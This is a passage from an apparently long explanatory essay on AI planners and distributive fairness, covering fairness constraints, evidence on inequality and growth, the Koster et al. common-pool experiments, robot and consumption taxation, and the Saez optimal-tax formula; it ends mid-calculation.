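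*Fair Policy Targeting* (2020) also finds that fairness constraints can harm both groups. It proposes that the planner instead first find all the policies under which neither group could be made better off without hurting the other, then pick the fairest of them. In the example of Dev's illness, this would rule out leaving the machine idle.

Similar problems have appeared outside simulations. After a 2022 settlement with the US Department of Justice, Meta changed how it delivers housing ads to reduce disparities in who sees them. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) found that the new system reduced disparities but raised advertisers' cost per person reached, so fewer people saw an ad for the same budget. The settlement allows Meta to reduce disparities by cutting access overall. The researchers' method reached more people in every group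 at a lower cost, so the loss came from how Meta met the limit rather than from the limit itself.

A limit may also change what companies invest in. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026) cites a 2022 result by Fu and colleagues that requiring equal impact can weaken companies' incentive to make their models accurate, which can leave everyone worse off, including the protected group.

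### Limits on acts

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick used the term "side constraint" for a different kind of limit. It forbids certain acts, such as taking what belongs to someone else, even when the act would lead to a better result. It does not set a target for the distribution. In Nozick's best-known example, a million people each pay 25 cents to watch the basketball player Wilt Chamberlain, who ends up with $250,000. Nozick argued that if the distribution was just beforehand and everyone paid willingly, the new one is also just, however unequal.

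An optimizer needs different information for each kind of limit. Outputs of 240 and 20 satisfy a floor of 20 however they came about. Whether they satisfy a side constraint depends on whether the machine hours belonged to Carla and whether she agreed to give them up. A program given only the final amounts can't check this, so the designer would also have to describe ownership and consent. People disagree about who is entitled to what.

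The two kinds of limit also differ in whether they can be traded against the total. A designer who learns that a floor has a shadow price of 2 can reasonably consider lowering it or replacing it with a weight. If the designer replaces a side constraint with a penalty for each violation, the planner will commit a violation whenever the gain exceeds the penalty. If the penalty also covers violations by other people, the planner will rob one person to prevent two robberies. Nozick rejected that conclusion because he thought a side constraint applies to what the agent itself does, although he left open whether it could give way to prevent a catastrophe. We can still calculate how much output a prohibition prevents, but for Nozick an ordinary gain in output would be no reason to relax it.

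Training methods with changing multipliers are therefore poorly suited to side constraints, since the program may break the limit while it learns and satisfy it only on average. That may be acceptable for an income floor in a simulated economy. To forbid an act, the designer should remove it from the program's options. Doing so can make a floor unreachable. If the planner may not take Carla's hours, Dev gets his 20 units only if she agrees, and the designer has to decide in advance which limit to relax if she refuses.

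## When inequality itself changes the total

A planner that only maximizes a total will still account for inequality if inequality changes how much people work, invest or cooperate. *Income Inequality and Economic Growth* (Capretti and Tonni, 2026) lists eight channels through which economists think inequality could slow growth and three through which it could speed growth. Simple models of a few of these channels show when and how much a planner would respond to inequality.

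### How inequality can raise or lower output

The best-known argument for inequality is that it rewards work. Suppose half the population can earn 3 an hour and the other half 1, and people work one hour for each unit of hourly take-home pay. Without a tax, a high earner works 3 hours for 9 units and a low earner works 1 hour for 1 unit, so together they earn 10. If the planner taxes earnings at 50 percent and shares the proceeds equally, everyone works half as long, and the two end up with 3.5 and 1.5. The gap shrinks from 8 to 2, but the total falls to 5, so a planner that maximizes total income sets no tax. The loss is smaller if the planner subtracts the burden of work from income. If that burden is half the square of the hours worked, which would lead people to choose these hours, the total falls by 25 percent instead of 50.

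Credit limits can work the other way. Suppose training costs 20 and later brings in 50, but nobody will lend the 20 because lenders can't make borrowers repay. If two people start with (90, 10), only the richer one can train, and their total becomes 130. If the planner first moves 10 to the poorer person, both can train and the total is 160. Moving more adds nothing, since (50, 50) also leads to 160. In a poorer society, inequality can raise the total. With (25, 5), one person can train and the total rises to 60, but with (15, 15) neither can, and it stays at 30. Oded Galor and Joseph Zeira published a well-known model based on credit limits in 1993.

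People may also refuse to cooperate if their share is too small. Suppose two people can produce 100 together but only 15 each alone, and either will refuse a share below 30 even when refusing costs them money. If a planner offers (80, 20), the second person refuses and the total is 30, while any split from (70, 30) to (30, 70) produces 100. A planner maximizing the total therefore has a reason to avoid extreme splits but no reason to prefer (50, 50) to (70, 30).

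Finally, inequality may weaken the institutions that production depends on, for example through corruption or unrest. Suppose an unequal policy produces 100 a year, with a 4 percent chance at the end of each year of a breakdown that permanently lowers output to 50. A more equal policy produces 97, with a 1 percent chance of the same breakdown. The unequal policy has the higher expected total over five years, but the more equal policy overtakes it by the sixth year and stays ahead. A planner that learns from five-year simulations would therefore choose the unequal policy, even if the simulations included breakdowns.

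### Evidence on inequality and growth

Most researchers who study this across countries estimate the combined effect of these channels by comparing inequality with later growth in output per person. Capretti and Tonni pooled 531 of these estimates from 33 articles. On average, annual growth was 0.019 percentage points lower for each additional point on a Gini scale from 0 to 100. At that rate, a ten-point rise would leave income a little under 5 percent lower after 25 years than it would otherwise have been.

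Journals and authors seem to favor statistically significant results. Capretti and Tonni estimate that results far from significance are about 40 percent as likely to be published as clearly significant ones. Correcting for this barely changes the average, which becomes 0.016, because the selection favors significant results whether they are positive or negative.

The variation around the average matters more than the average itself. The underlying effects have a standard deviation of 0.066, about four times the size of the average. If they followed a bell curve, more inequality would go with faster growth in about 40 percent of cases. Some of this variation reflects real differences between countries, and some comes from the researchers' methods.

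| Feature of the estimate | Shift in the estimated effect of one Gini point on annual growth |
|---|---|
| Compares countries with each other instead of following them over time | −0.067 |
| Measures inequality after taxes and transfers | −0.060 |
| Covers high-income countries | +0.024 |
| Uses fixed effects, which compare each country only with itself | +0.127 |

All these shifts are larger than the average effect, so the choice of method can easily change the sign of the estimate. Early studies compared countries' inequality with their growth over the next 25 to 40 years, and mostly found that unequal countries grew more slowly. But unequal countries differ from equal ones in many other lasting ways. In the late 1990s, better data let researchers follow each country over periods of five to ten years, and these studies tended to find that inequality raised growth.

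Later work has cast doubt on that finding too. Capretti and Tonni report that Scholl and Klasen (2019) traced it largely to Eastern Europe in the 1990s, where the Soviet collapse raised inequality and an economic recovery followed. Banerjee and Duflo (2003) found that growth slowed after inequality either rose or fell. They attributed this to errors in measuring inequality, which are worse during economic crises.

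Researchers also disagree about which countries inequality harms. Capretti and Tonni find that it does more damage in developing countries. The World Economic Forum's *How does income inequality affect economic growth?* (2015) reports the opposite. In its estimates, one more Gini point raises output per person by 2.3 percent in a country at the 25th percentile of initial income and lowers it by 5.3 percent in one at the 75th. The credit model can produce this pattern, because in a very poor society only an unequal distribution leaves anyone with enough to invest. DiMaria's *Economic growth and income inequality* (2025) finds a link only in middle-income countries, where it is mostly negative. The World Inequality Lab (2025) finds that equality and development have gone together since 1800, but development may have caused some of the equality.

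The Gini coefficient may also be the wrong measure. Capretti and Tonni cite a 2005 study by Voitchovsky in which inequality among the rich helped growth and inequality among the poor hurt it, and a more recent study by Marrero and Servén in which inequality harmed growth only through its association with poverty. If that is right, a planner optimizing for growth should make sure poor people can invest, and need not reduce the Gini coefficient for its own sake. *Inequality and growth*, a review published by the UN University's WIDER institute, adds that inequality of wealth, land or opportunity differs from inequality of income.

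A planner can't use any of these estimates to predict what a particular policy will do. A government can lower the Gini coefficient by paying for poor people's training or by confiscating savings, and the two would have very different effects on output. A designer would learn more from evidence on how the people affected respond to the policies the planner can choose.

### A planner trained only on the total

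Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, provide evidence of this kind for a small game. Four players depend on a common pool that starts with 200 units. In each round, a planner decides how much of the pool to give each player, and players keep as much of their share as they like. Whatever they return grows by 40 percent and goes back into the pool, which holds at most 200 units. The game ends if the pool runs out.

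If the planner hands out all 200 units and the players keep everything, they get nothing in later rounds. If they return five sevenths, about 143 units, the pool refills completely and they can keep about 57 in every round. Each player still does better in the short run by keeping more and letting the others refill the pool.

The planner's reward was the total amount that all players kept over the whole game, with no term for equality. As in the earlier voting experiments, the planner learned on simulated players that imitated people. Koster, Pîslar and colleagues then tested it with 640 new participants in 160 groups, who played 40 rounds without knowing in advance how many there would be. Forty groups played under the planner and forty under each of three simple rules: equal shares, shares in proportion to what each player had returned in the previous round, and an even mixture of the two.

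| Rule | Total kept by players | Gini coefficient | Games that lasted 40 rounds | Share of those games with all four players still active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | lowest | about 0.1 | 5% | all |
| Mixture | low | about 0.1 | 30% | all |
| Proportional shares | highest of the three simple rules | just under 0.4 | 60% | none |
| Trained planner | about 150% above proportional | just over 0.2 | 65% | 55% |

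Under equal shares, players could keep everything they received and still get their next share, and the pool usually collapsed. Under proportional shares, a player who returned nothing in one round received nothing in the next, so they had nothing to return and could never rejoin. Often only one player was left sustaining the pool.

The trained planner also cut off players who returned nothing, but usually for only one to five rounds, and then brought them back with a generous offer. It was strict when the pool was low and shared more equally as the pool filled.

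Bringing back less cooperative players probably raises the total largely because the pool is capped. Suppose the pool is full at 200 units and the remaining players return 90 percent of what they get. The 180 units they return would grow to 252, but the pool holds only 200, so 52 are lost and the players keep 20. Including people who return less lets the group keep more without shrinking the pool. Koster, Pîslar and colleagues report that readmitting excluded players brought the average return close to the ideal five sevenths under a simpler rule modeled on the planner's.

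Equality rose with the total only in some comparisons. The planner's outcomes were more equal than those under proportional shares but less equal than those under the other two rules, where everyone got little. Among the planner's games that lasted 40 rounds, those with a higher total tended to have a lower Gini coefficient, meaning less inequality (a correlation of −0.5). Among those that ended early, a higher total went with more inequality (0.81). Under proportional shares, a higher total went with more inequality whether the game lasted 40 rounds or ended early.

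The simpler rule shows more clearly how equally the pool had to be shared to reach the total. It mixes equal and proportional shares, and the weight on equal shares is the fraction of the pool that is full, raised to the power of 22. When the pool is full, at 200 units, everyone gets the same share. The weight on equal shares falls to about a third at 190 units and a tenth at 180. In a second experiment, this rule produced about the same total as the trained planner, with a lower Gini coefficient.

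Koster, Pîslar and colleagues then trained a new planner on data that included games under these better rules. They tested it against the simpler rule, with 80 groups under each. The new planner produced a slightly higher total but less equal outcomes. Participants judged the simpler rule fairer and easier to understand, and preferred to play under it again.

The planner kept its advantage as players gained experience. When groups played three games in a row, the total rose from the first game to the third under the new planner and fell under proportional shares. But the game favors equality because every player's returns grow by the same 40 percent. The planner never has to choose between sharing equally and giving resources to whoever uses them best, as a planner must with Carla and Dev's machine. The players were also all online participants from Britain and the United States.

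### When the simulated people are wrong

The common-pool planner did well because its simulated players behaved much like real ones. In their earlier work on planners trained to win votes, Koster and colleagues tested what happens when simulated players behave less like people. They trained a second planner the same way, but replaced the players that imitated people with "rational" ones that had learned to maximize their own returns. Then 736 people played ten rounds under each planner and voted.

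When players started with unequal endowments, the planner trained on rational players paid the fund mainly to the three poorer players in each group of four and neglected the richest. Real people in the richest position soon stopped contributing, and the group's total was lower than under the planner trained on human behavior. Overall, 57.2 percent voted for the planner trained on human behavior, even though the other planner favored three of the four players. When everyone started with the same amount, the two planners did about equally well, and 47.9 percent voted for the one trained on human behavior.

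The poorer players lost out as well because the fund depended heavily on the richest player's contribution. With endowments of (10, 2, 2, 2), the fund grows to 25.6 coins if everyone contributes everything, but only to 9.6 if the richest player contributes nothing. With full contributions, the planner can pay the richest player the 10 coins they would have kept by not contributing and still have 5.2 for each of the others. If the richest player withdraws, the planner has at most 3.2 for each of the others. So withdrawal can limit redistribution as well as inequality, depending on who loses little by leaving and how much the others need them.

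Both planners in this experiment maximized votes, so the fall in the total was a side effect. But the same error would mislead a planner that maximizes a total, because it can account only for responses in its model. In the credit example, if the designer assumes that everyone can borrow, both people train at (90, 10) in the model, and the predicted total is 160 with or without a transfer. The planner then has no reason to help the poorer person, although in reality a transfer of 10 would raise the total by 30.

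Leaving out a channel therefore amounts to assuming its effect is zero. If a model includes the effect of taxes on work but not credit limits or cooperation, greater equality can only lower the total. If it includes credit limits but not the effect of taxes on work, the planner will redistribute more than is best for its own objective. Before interpreting a planner's preference for equality or inequality, a designer should list the channels that matter in the real setting and check that the simulated people can respond through each of them.

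### If AI does most of the work

Most of these channels depend on people's work, so they weaken if AI makes that work unimportant to output. Suppose machines produce 990 units and people produce 10. The 50 percent tax on earnings still halves what people produce, but the total falls by only 0.5 percent. If competition from AI reduces the return on training from 50 to 10, nobody will pay 20 for it, and moving money to the poorer person no longer raises the total. If a machine can replace someone who walks away from a joint project, the total falls only slightly.

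Some writers conclude that AI would weaken the practical reasons for equality. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of what people can do, would give society less reason to care about people and would entrench those who already hold power. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* makes a similar argument from history. Rich economies have depended on people who gained enough power to demand democracy and then used it to demand a share of the wealth. The essay predicts less redistribution because cheap AI labor removes much of that pressure, though it says existing democracies may last for a while.

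But the best-known argument for inequality would also fail if people's effort hardly affected output, because a planner would have little reason to reward effort with high pay and could tax earnings heavily with almost no loss of output. The distribution of capital would also matter more. As *Capital in the 22nd Century* points out, concentrated ownership causes much income inequality only if capital earns a large share of all income. If the richest tenth own 80 percent of capital and earn 20 percent of wages, they receive 38 percent of all income when capital earns 30 percent of the total, and 74 percent when it earns 90 percent.

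Defenders of inequality could then appeal to investment instead of work. Among the channels Capretti and Tonni list, rich people may save a larger share of their income, and inequality may encourage research and development. If taxes on owners slowed the building of machines that produce almost everything, the loss could be large. A planner's choice would depend mainly on how much taxes slowed this building, and estimates from economies that ran on human labor are a poor guide to that.

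Institutions may matter even if most people's work does not. In *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, the economist Roger Myerson (2026) divides workers into "caretakers", who have to be physically present, and "networkers", who process information and can work from home. New technology greatly increased the share of networkers in the twentieth century, and Myerson thinks this educated middle class may have helped democracy spread. AI could in principle replace any networker. It also makes large organizations cheaper to run, so a few people could direct much of the world's resources. This concentration of power could undermine political institutions. Myerson describes all current predictions about AI's social impact as informed speculation.

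Brookings' *AI's economic peril to democracy* describes how the damage could reinforce itself. Inequality increases corruption and the influence of elites, and a weaker democracy is then less able to reduce inequality. Page (2026), in *AI and democracy*, describes both a hopeful possibility and a darker one. In the hopeful one, citizens could use AI to check politicians' claims against the evidence and their past statements, which today takes time and expertise. Stronger accountability might offset some of the harm from inequality, but easier fact-checking would not restore the bargaining power of people whose labor nobody needs.

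For a planner that maximizes output, weaker institutions matter only if they reduce output. Corruption or unrest could halt production, which would give a planner that looked far enough ahead a reason to prevent extreme inequality. But a small group might run a stable and very productive economy in which nobody else has any say. Total output would not reflect that loss, so a designer who values democracy for its own sake has to protect it separately.

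*It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* suggests that in a rich enough world, even a tiny amount of redistribution, together with private charity, might let the poor live very well. A planner that maximizes total output would also reject this small amount of support for people who no longer produce anything if the payments cost anything to administer and did not raise production.

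## Leaving distribution to taxes and transfers

In the machine example, the floor that guaranteed Dev 20 units left Carla with 240 and lowered the total from 300 to 260. If the planner instead gave Carla all 100 hours and the government then moved 40 of her 300 units to Dev, Carla would have 260 and Dev 40, each 20 more than under the floor. The strongest defense of a planner that ignores inequality is that it makes the total as large as possible and a separate tax system then shares it out.

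The example assumes that Carla produces just as much even though she knows she will owe 40 units. Several well-known results in economics describe when the two jobs can be separated, and each depends on what the government can tax.

### Three theorems and their assumptions

According to the second welfare theorem, markets can reach any efficient outcome (one that allows no Pareto improvement), including very equal ones, once the government has made the right lump-sum transfers. The theorem holds when there are competitive markets for everything, no side effects such as pollution, and suitably convex tastes and technology. The size of a lump-sum transfer doesn't depend on anything the person does. If Carla owes 40 units however much she makes, she keeps whatever extra she makes.

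To set such transfers, the government has to know who is more productive without relying on earnings, since a tax on earnings gives people a reason to earn less. *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) suggests that the difficulty of getting this information may matter less with very advanced AI. But a tax on predicted ability would be the same for a surgeon and for a teacher who could have been a surgeon, and many people would object to that.

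In 1971 Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees showed that a government can keep production efficient even without lump-sum transfers, provided it can set a separate tax or subsidy on every good and every kind of labor and there are no untaxed profits. Suppose a firm can do a job with a robot that costs 90 or with labor that costs 100. A 20 percent tax raises the price of the robot to 108, so the firm hires people, and the job uses 10 more in resources than necessary. A government that wants to help those workers could instead top up the pay for their kind of labor without changing what any firm pays. Under these assumptions, a planner that only organizes production should never waste inputs, however much the government cares about inequality.

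Anthony Atkinson and Joseph Stiglitz (1976) proved that taxing yachts more heavily than food adds nothing to a well-designed income tax if people share the same tastes and if their preferences among goods do not depend on how much they work. Under those conditions, the government can learn nothing about someone's earning power from their purchases that it can't already learn from their income. A yacht tax still discourages high earnings, because it reduces what those earnings can buy, and it also pushes people away from the goods they want. According to Korinek and Lockwood, economists widely regard the condition on preferences as a reasonable approximation for most goods, though a poor one for some.

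### Distorting work twice

Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) extended this reasoning to government programs in *Distributional Objectives Should Affect Taxes but Not Program Choice or Design*. Kaplow and Shavell (1994) applied it to legal rules in *Why the Legal System Is Less Efficient than the Income Tax in Redistributing Income*. Their argument covers most of the decisions someone might use an AI planner for.

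Suppose the city with the traffic lights can save time either on a road that high earners use or on one that an equal number of low earners use. As before, a high earner would pay 50 for the time saved and a low earner would pay 10.

| Policy | Gain to a high earner | Gain to a low earner | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lights favor low earners | 0 | 10 | −10 |
| Lights favor high earners, taxes unchanged | 50 | 0 | +50 |
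| Lights favor high earners, who each pay 30 more tax to fund 30 for each low earner | 20 | 30 | −10 |

The last column shows how each policy changes the reward for being a high earner. Someone deciding whether to train for a better job or work longer hours will compare the two positions, so the first and third policies discourage work equally. But everyone is better off by 20 under the third. Using the lights to help low earners therefore discourages work as much as the equivalent tax would, and it also gives the time savings to people who value them less. Viscusi's objection to income weights for flood protection has the same form.

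The argument is that, of two ways to redistribute the same amount, one causes an additional economic loss. This can be true even if taxes do harm too. But the argument does assume that the government adjusts taxes when the city retimes the lights, and that everyone with the same income values the saved time equally.

### When the transfer never comes

If the city favors the high earners and nobody changes the tax schedule, the low earners get nothing, but the decision still passes the Kaldor-Hicks test. Low earners do better on average with the 10 from the lights if their chance of receiving the payment of 30 is below one third.

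When the gains from a government's thousands of decisions fall more or less at random, a defender of the total can plausibly argue that people who lose from one decision will gain from another. But a planner that adds up money will tend to favor richer people each time, so its designer should score the incomes people would have under existing taxes, not under taxes that a better government might set.

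The winners may also live in another country. Windfall Trust's *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI* warns that advanced AI could shrink most countries' tax bases, because income would shift from labor to capital and profits would become concentrated. It proposes a global tax on corporate profits, with higher rates for the most profitable companies. Without such an agreement, a government can't tax gains that arise outside its tax jurisdiction, even if the worldwide total has risen.

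### When taxes cannot find the losers

In the traffic example, a high earner who never drives would pay the extra 30 and gain nothing. The tax office knows only people's incomes, so it cannot exempt that person.

The same difficulty arises when technology displaces workers. Suppose 100 people earn 30,000 a year, and ten of them earned 50,000 until a machine took over their work. Making up the loss would cost 200,000 a year if the government could identify the ten. If it can see only current income, it has to pay all 100 people, which would cost two million. How much this matters depends on the objective. A planner that maximizes the sum of the logarithms of income gives no weight to past earnings, so it would value helping the other 90 just as much. Someone who thinks society owes compensation to people who lose their jobs would need a policy that targets the loss itself. Litan's *A detailed,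 affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era* proposes insuring workers against such disruption.

### What people reveal in a market

Two people with the same income may differ greatly in how much they need money, perhaps because one has medical debts. An income tax treats them alike. But the person in debt may accept a lower price for something they sell, so choices in the market can provide evidence of need that is missing from income data.

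Dworczak, Kominers and Akbarpour (2021), in *Redistribution Through Markets*, worked out when a planner should use this information. In their model, buyers and sellers trade a single kind of good, and the planner cannot observe how much anyone values it or how much they need money. If sellers as a group are poorer than buyers, or the reverse, the best policy charges buyers more than it pays sellers and divides the difference equally among the poorer group. If the inequality is among sellers, the planner may do better by paying more than the competitive price and using a lottery to choose who gets to sell.

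Paying sellers more than the competitive price can waste part of the extra money. For example, a planner might need 20 units from 100 possible sellers, whose lowest acceptable prices are spread evenly between 0 and 100. At the competitive price of 20, the planner pays 400, and the sellers gain 200 over their lowest acceptable prices. If the planner pays 40 per unit, about 40 people want to sell, and a lottery picks half of them. The planner then pays 800, and the sellers gain 400. The extra 400 in spending adds only 200 to the sellers' gains, because some of the units come from people who were more reluctant to sell.

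The higher price can therefore be worthwhile only if an extra dollar is worth more than twice as much to the people who gain as to the people who pay for it. By the same logic, *Redistribution Through Markets* finds that when sellers' lowest acceptable prices are spread evenly, departing from the competitive price can be best only if money is worth more than twice as much to the sellers who would accept the least as to the average seller. The number of units traded must also be low enough.

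Selling something below its competitive price is harder to justify. In the corresponding example with buyers, some people are willing to pay almost nothing, and many of the poorest would not buy even at a discount. A planner that can divide the revenue equally among everyone always does better by charging the competitive price. This result depends on willingness to pay being the only evidence of need, and a hospital that can examine its patients has better evidence.

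Other research studies redistribution that uses customer data instead of lotteries. *Redistribution Through Market Segmentation* (Augias, Ghersengorin and Barreto, 2024) examines a regulator that decides how a monopolist may divide its customers into groups with different prices. The groupings that redistribute best lead the seller to charge richer customers more than poorer ones. They may leave the seller with extra profit, so they do not always maximize customers' total surplus.

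### Taxing robots

Production efficiency requires a separate tax for each kind of labor. Real income taxes depend on how much people earn, not on whether they earned it by welding or writing software. *Robots, Trade, and Luddism* (Costinot and Werning, 2022) explains that if robots replace routine workers, a tax on robots raises demand for those workers and thus their wages. This narrows the pay gap before income tax, so the government can set lower income tax rates, which discourage less work. This benefit may be worth some loss of output.

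The loss is worth accepting only for a small tax. In an April 2022 draft, Costinot and Werning calculated an efficient tax on robots of 3.78 to 6.42 percent. Dizikes (2022), in *Should we tax robots?*, gives a range of 1 to 3.7 percent for the version in the *Review of Economic Studies*. The corresponding taxes on imports are close to 0.1 percent or lower in both versions.

These figures don't depend on how much anyone dislikes inequality. The formula finds the robot tax that, together with a change in income tax, keeps the distribution of wellbeing unchanged at the lowest cost. It requires only an estimate of how robots affect wages at different income levels. Costinot and Werning took that estimate from a study of the United States between 1990 and 2007, in which one more robot per 1,000 workers lowered wages by about 0.4 percent. Industrial robots of that period are a weak guide to AI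 systems that do office work, so the percentages could change a lot with new data, though the method would still apply.

More automation does not necessarily call for a higher tax on robots. In a simple version of Costinot and Werning's model, cheaper robots increase inequality but lower the best tax on them. Dizikes explains that once an economy has many robots, each additional one may have less effect on wages. In an earlier version of their paper, Costinot and Werning proved that better technology is always welcome in their model, even though the government can use only limited taxes. This assumes that the government chooses those taxes well. They say that if it had no way to redistribute at all, keeping the old technology might be better.

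*Should Robots be Taxed?* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2022) focuses on people who trained for routine jobs and can no longer switch. The best policy in its model taxes robots while these people are still working. The tax falls to zero once they retire, because later generations can choose their skills with automation in mind.

In *Optimal Taxation of Robots*, Thuemmel (2023) finds that the best policy subsidizes robots while they are expensive and taxes them as they get cheaper. Adjusting the income tax achieves most of the possible gain, and taxing robots differently from other equipment adds almost nothing. This supports leaving distribution to taxes and transfers in practice, even though the theorem behind that approach no longer holds exactly.

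Beraja and Zorzi, in *Inefficient Automation*, reach a different conclusion because displaced workers in their model take a long time to find new work and cannot borrow enough to live on in the meantime. Firms ignore this hardship when they decide how fast to automate. Slowing automation can therefore be efficient even for a government with no preference for redistribution, and the best pace in the model is considerably slower than the market's. Santens (2026), in *A 4-Day Workweek, Medicare for All*, describes a similar argument from *The AI Layoff Trap* by Falk and Tsoukalas, which holds that companies in an automation race cannot stop on their own even when they expect the race to hurt them, and that a tax on automation would correct this.

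In 2018, South Korea cut its tax credit for automation from 7 to 3 percent for large firms, and robot installations fell afterwards, according to a study summarized by ITIF (2026), a think tank that warns against robot taxes. The drop suggests that firms respond to such taxes, but it does not show whether workers were better off.

A designer who wants to favor technology that helps workers also has to identify it. Tadepalli (2026), in *There's no such thing as pro-worker AI*, argues that a technology's effect on workers depends more on the economy than on the technology itself. If automation makes a product much cheaper, people may buy so much more of it that the industry needs more workers than before. A planner that taxed every labor-saving machine could therefore reduce the demand for labor.

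### Public finance when labor earns little

All of this assumes that there is enough labor income to tax. Korinek and Lockwood ask what happens as AI reduces labor's share of output. In their model, with the amount of capital held fixed, the most that a tax on labor can raise, as a share of output, is

s / (1 + e × s)

where s is labor's share of output and e measures how strongly people cut their work when take-home pay falls. The following figures use e = 0.5.

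| Labor's share of output | Tax rate that raises the most | Revenue as a share of output |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 77% | 46% |
| 45% | 82% | 37% |
| 10% | 95% | 10% |

Taxes in the United States raise about 25 percent of output, so if labor's share of output fell to 10 percent, even an extreme tax on labor could not replace them. If output grew about fivefold, the revenue would be as large in absolute terms as before, but the government would still have a strong reason to look for other sources.

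Korinek and Lockwood recommend taxing consumption. A constant consumption tax of 25 percent has the same effect as a 20 percent tax on wages and a one-time 20 percent tax on existing wealth. Unlike a tax on the return to capital, it does not discourage saving, because it reduces what people can buy now and later by the same proportion.

If labor no longer matters, a consumption tax can in principle remove almost all inequality. Suppose two people have 90 and 10 to spend, and the government splits the tax revenue equally between them. With a 100 percent tax, they consume 70 and 30. With a 900 percent tax, they consume 54 and 46, and the total is still 100. In practice, people would evade such a tax or make more things at home. Korinek and Lockwood therefore accept some tax on the return to capital when the consumption tax can't go high enough.

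Korinek and Lockwood also use production efficiency to decide how to tax AI. They would tax AI services that people buy for themselves and exempt those that businesses use to produce something else. Taxes on robots or computing hardware would discourage investment, so they would reserve such taxes mainly for a later stage, when autonomous AI systems use a growing share of resources for purposes that benefit no human. Consumption taxes would miss that activity, and a planner that maximized total output would count it as success. They compare the problem to harvesting a growing stock. In a simple version, the best yearly tax on these systems' capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, which economists commonly put at about 4 percent.

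### The case for the tools that already exist

Other writers think the welfare state can handle the change without new kinds of policy. Bruenig (2026), in *Labor-saving technologies 🤝 the welfare state*, points out that people in the United States already move from a job to joblessness more than 60 million times a year. Unemployment benefits, child allowances, public health care and similar programs can support them whatever the cause of their job loss. If wealth becomes too concentrated, governments can tax corporations and own more capital themselves. Bruenig also doubts that a few AI companies will capture most of the income, because hundreds of models compete and many are free to run.

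Higher productivity should make transfer programs easier to fund. The Argument's *We may miss the sweatshops* says these programs are limited today by real scarcity and by the worry that taxes and benefits discourage work. Both limits weaken if machines do more of the work.

In *How Much Redistribution Will AI Require?*, Tabarrok (2026) assumes that output per person would grow by 2 percent a year without AI and that labor receives 60 percent of output. If AI raises growth to 5 percent, output after ten years is about 34 percent higher than it would have been. Labor's share could then fall to about 45 percent, and workers as a group would still earn as much as they would have without AI. *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie* (Tabarrok, 2026) cites an extreme scenario from Anthropic's economists with nearly the same result. In that scenario, output in 2030 is 32.4 percent higher than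 without AI, labor's share falls to 45.2 percent, and total labor income hardly changes.

This is a good answer to the fear that workers as a group must become poorer, but it does not show that inequality would stay the same. In Anthropic's scenario, capital owners' income rises by about 81 percent while labor income does not change. Even with total labor income unchanged, some workers could lose their jobs while others earn more.

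Korinek and Lockwood partly agree with the optimists, because many countries already have substantial consumption taxes and could expand them without much disruption. *Economic Policy for AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper, uses an automated system to compare 24 policies and recommends building on a negative income tax, which pays people whose income falls below a set level. Economists have discussed that idea for decades. Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, expects bigger changes, perhaps comparable to the creation of the welfare state or the modern income tax.

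It is less clear whether voters would support the transfers. Bruenig cites a poll in which 54 percent of Americans wanted the government to respond to AI unemployment by creating well-paid jobs, and only 17 percent favored direct income support. Bruenig takes this as a sign of poor public debate about policy. It is also a reason for someone designing a planner not to assume that the transfers will happen.

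## Training a planner to set taxes in a simulated economy

Since 2020, several research groups have used AI planners to set taxes and transfers in simulated economies, where each tax schedule changes how much people work, trade or save. How much equality matters depends on how the planner is scored. In the simplest of these economies, the best tax can be zero or high, depending on how much weight the score gives to different people.

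### The problem a tax planner has to solve

The economist James Mirrlees set out the basic problem in 1971. Workers differ in skill, so some earn more than others for the same effort. The government can observe income but not skill, so it announces a tax schedule based on income, and each worker decides how much to work under it. The Mirrlees problem is to find the schedule that gives the highest social welfare once everyone has responded.

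The government can take only so much from high earners, because they can choose to earn less. In the earlier example of a tax on earnings, workers have wages of either 1 or 3 an hour and an effort cost of half the square of the hours they work. A low-wage worker needs an hour to earn 1, at an effort cost of 0.5, while a high-wage worker needs only twenty minutes, at an effort cost of 0.06. If taxes on higher incomes rise too far, the high-wage worker does better by earning 1 and paying the same tax as the low-wage worker.

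### The Saez formula

In 2001 the economist Emmanuel Saez expressed the solution in quantities that economists can try to estimate. The best marginal tax rate at an income z is

(1 − G) / (1 − G + a × e)

- G is how much an extra dollar counts, on average, when it goes to people who earn more than z, relative to the average for the whole population. If G is 1, the government gains nothing by moving money from them to everyone.
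- a is large when many people earn about z and few earn more. It equals z times the share of people per dollar of income at z, divided by the share who earn more than z.
- e is the elasticity of income, the percentage by which people's income rises when the share they keep of each extra dollar rises by 1 percent.

An appendix to *LLM Economist* derives the formula by raising the tax rate slightly in a narrow band of incomes. Suppose one person earns between 50,000 and 51,000, twenty people earn more, and the rate in that band rises by 1 percentage point. Each of the twenty pays 10 more, so the government collects another 200 and shares it equally among the population. If G is 0.4, their loss counts as 80, leaving a net gain of 120.

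But the person in the band now keeps less of each extra dollar and so works less. Here a is 2.5, and if e is 0.25, the formula gives a rate of 49 percent. At that rate, the person earns about 245 less, and the government loses 49 percent of that, or about 120. The gain and the loss cancel, so no small change to the rate would be an improvement.

This reasoning assumes that a higher rate in one band changes only the work of people in that band, and that no worker's choice affects another worker's income. G, a and e may also change when taxes change, so a government has to repeat the calculation until the rates settle.

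### Two workers and a flat tax

We can solve the problem exactly for the two workers with wages of 1 and 3 if the government uses a flat tax and returns the revenue in equal shares. Each worker's utility is income after tax and rebate, minus the cost of effort. At a tax rate t, the lower-wage worker works 1 − t hours and earns 1 − t before tax, while the higher-wage worker works 3(1 − t) hours and earns 9(1 − t), so total output is 10(1 − t).

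With equal weights, the sum of their utilities is 5(1 − t²), which is highest when the tax is zero. Utility rises in proportion to income here, so moving a dollar from one worker to the other leaves the sum unchanged, but the tax discourages both from working.

Now weight each worker's utility by the inverse of their income. The second worker always earns nine times as much before tax as the first, so the weights are 0.9 and 0.1. The score becomes

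0.9(1 − t)² + 5t(1 − t)

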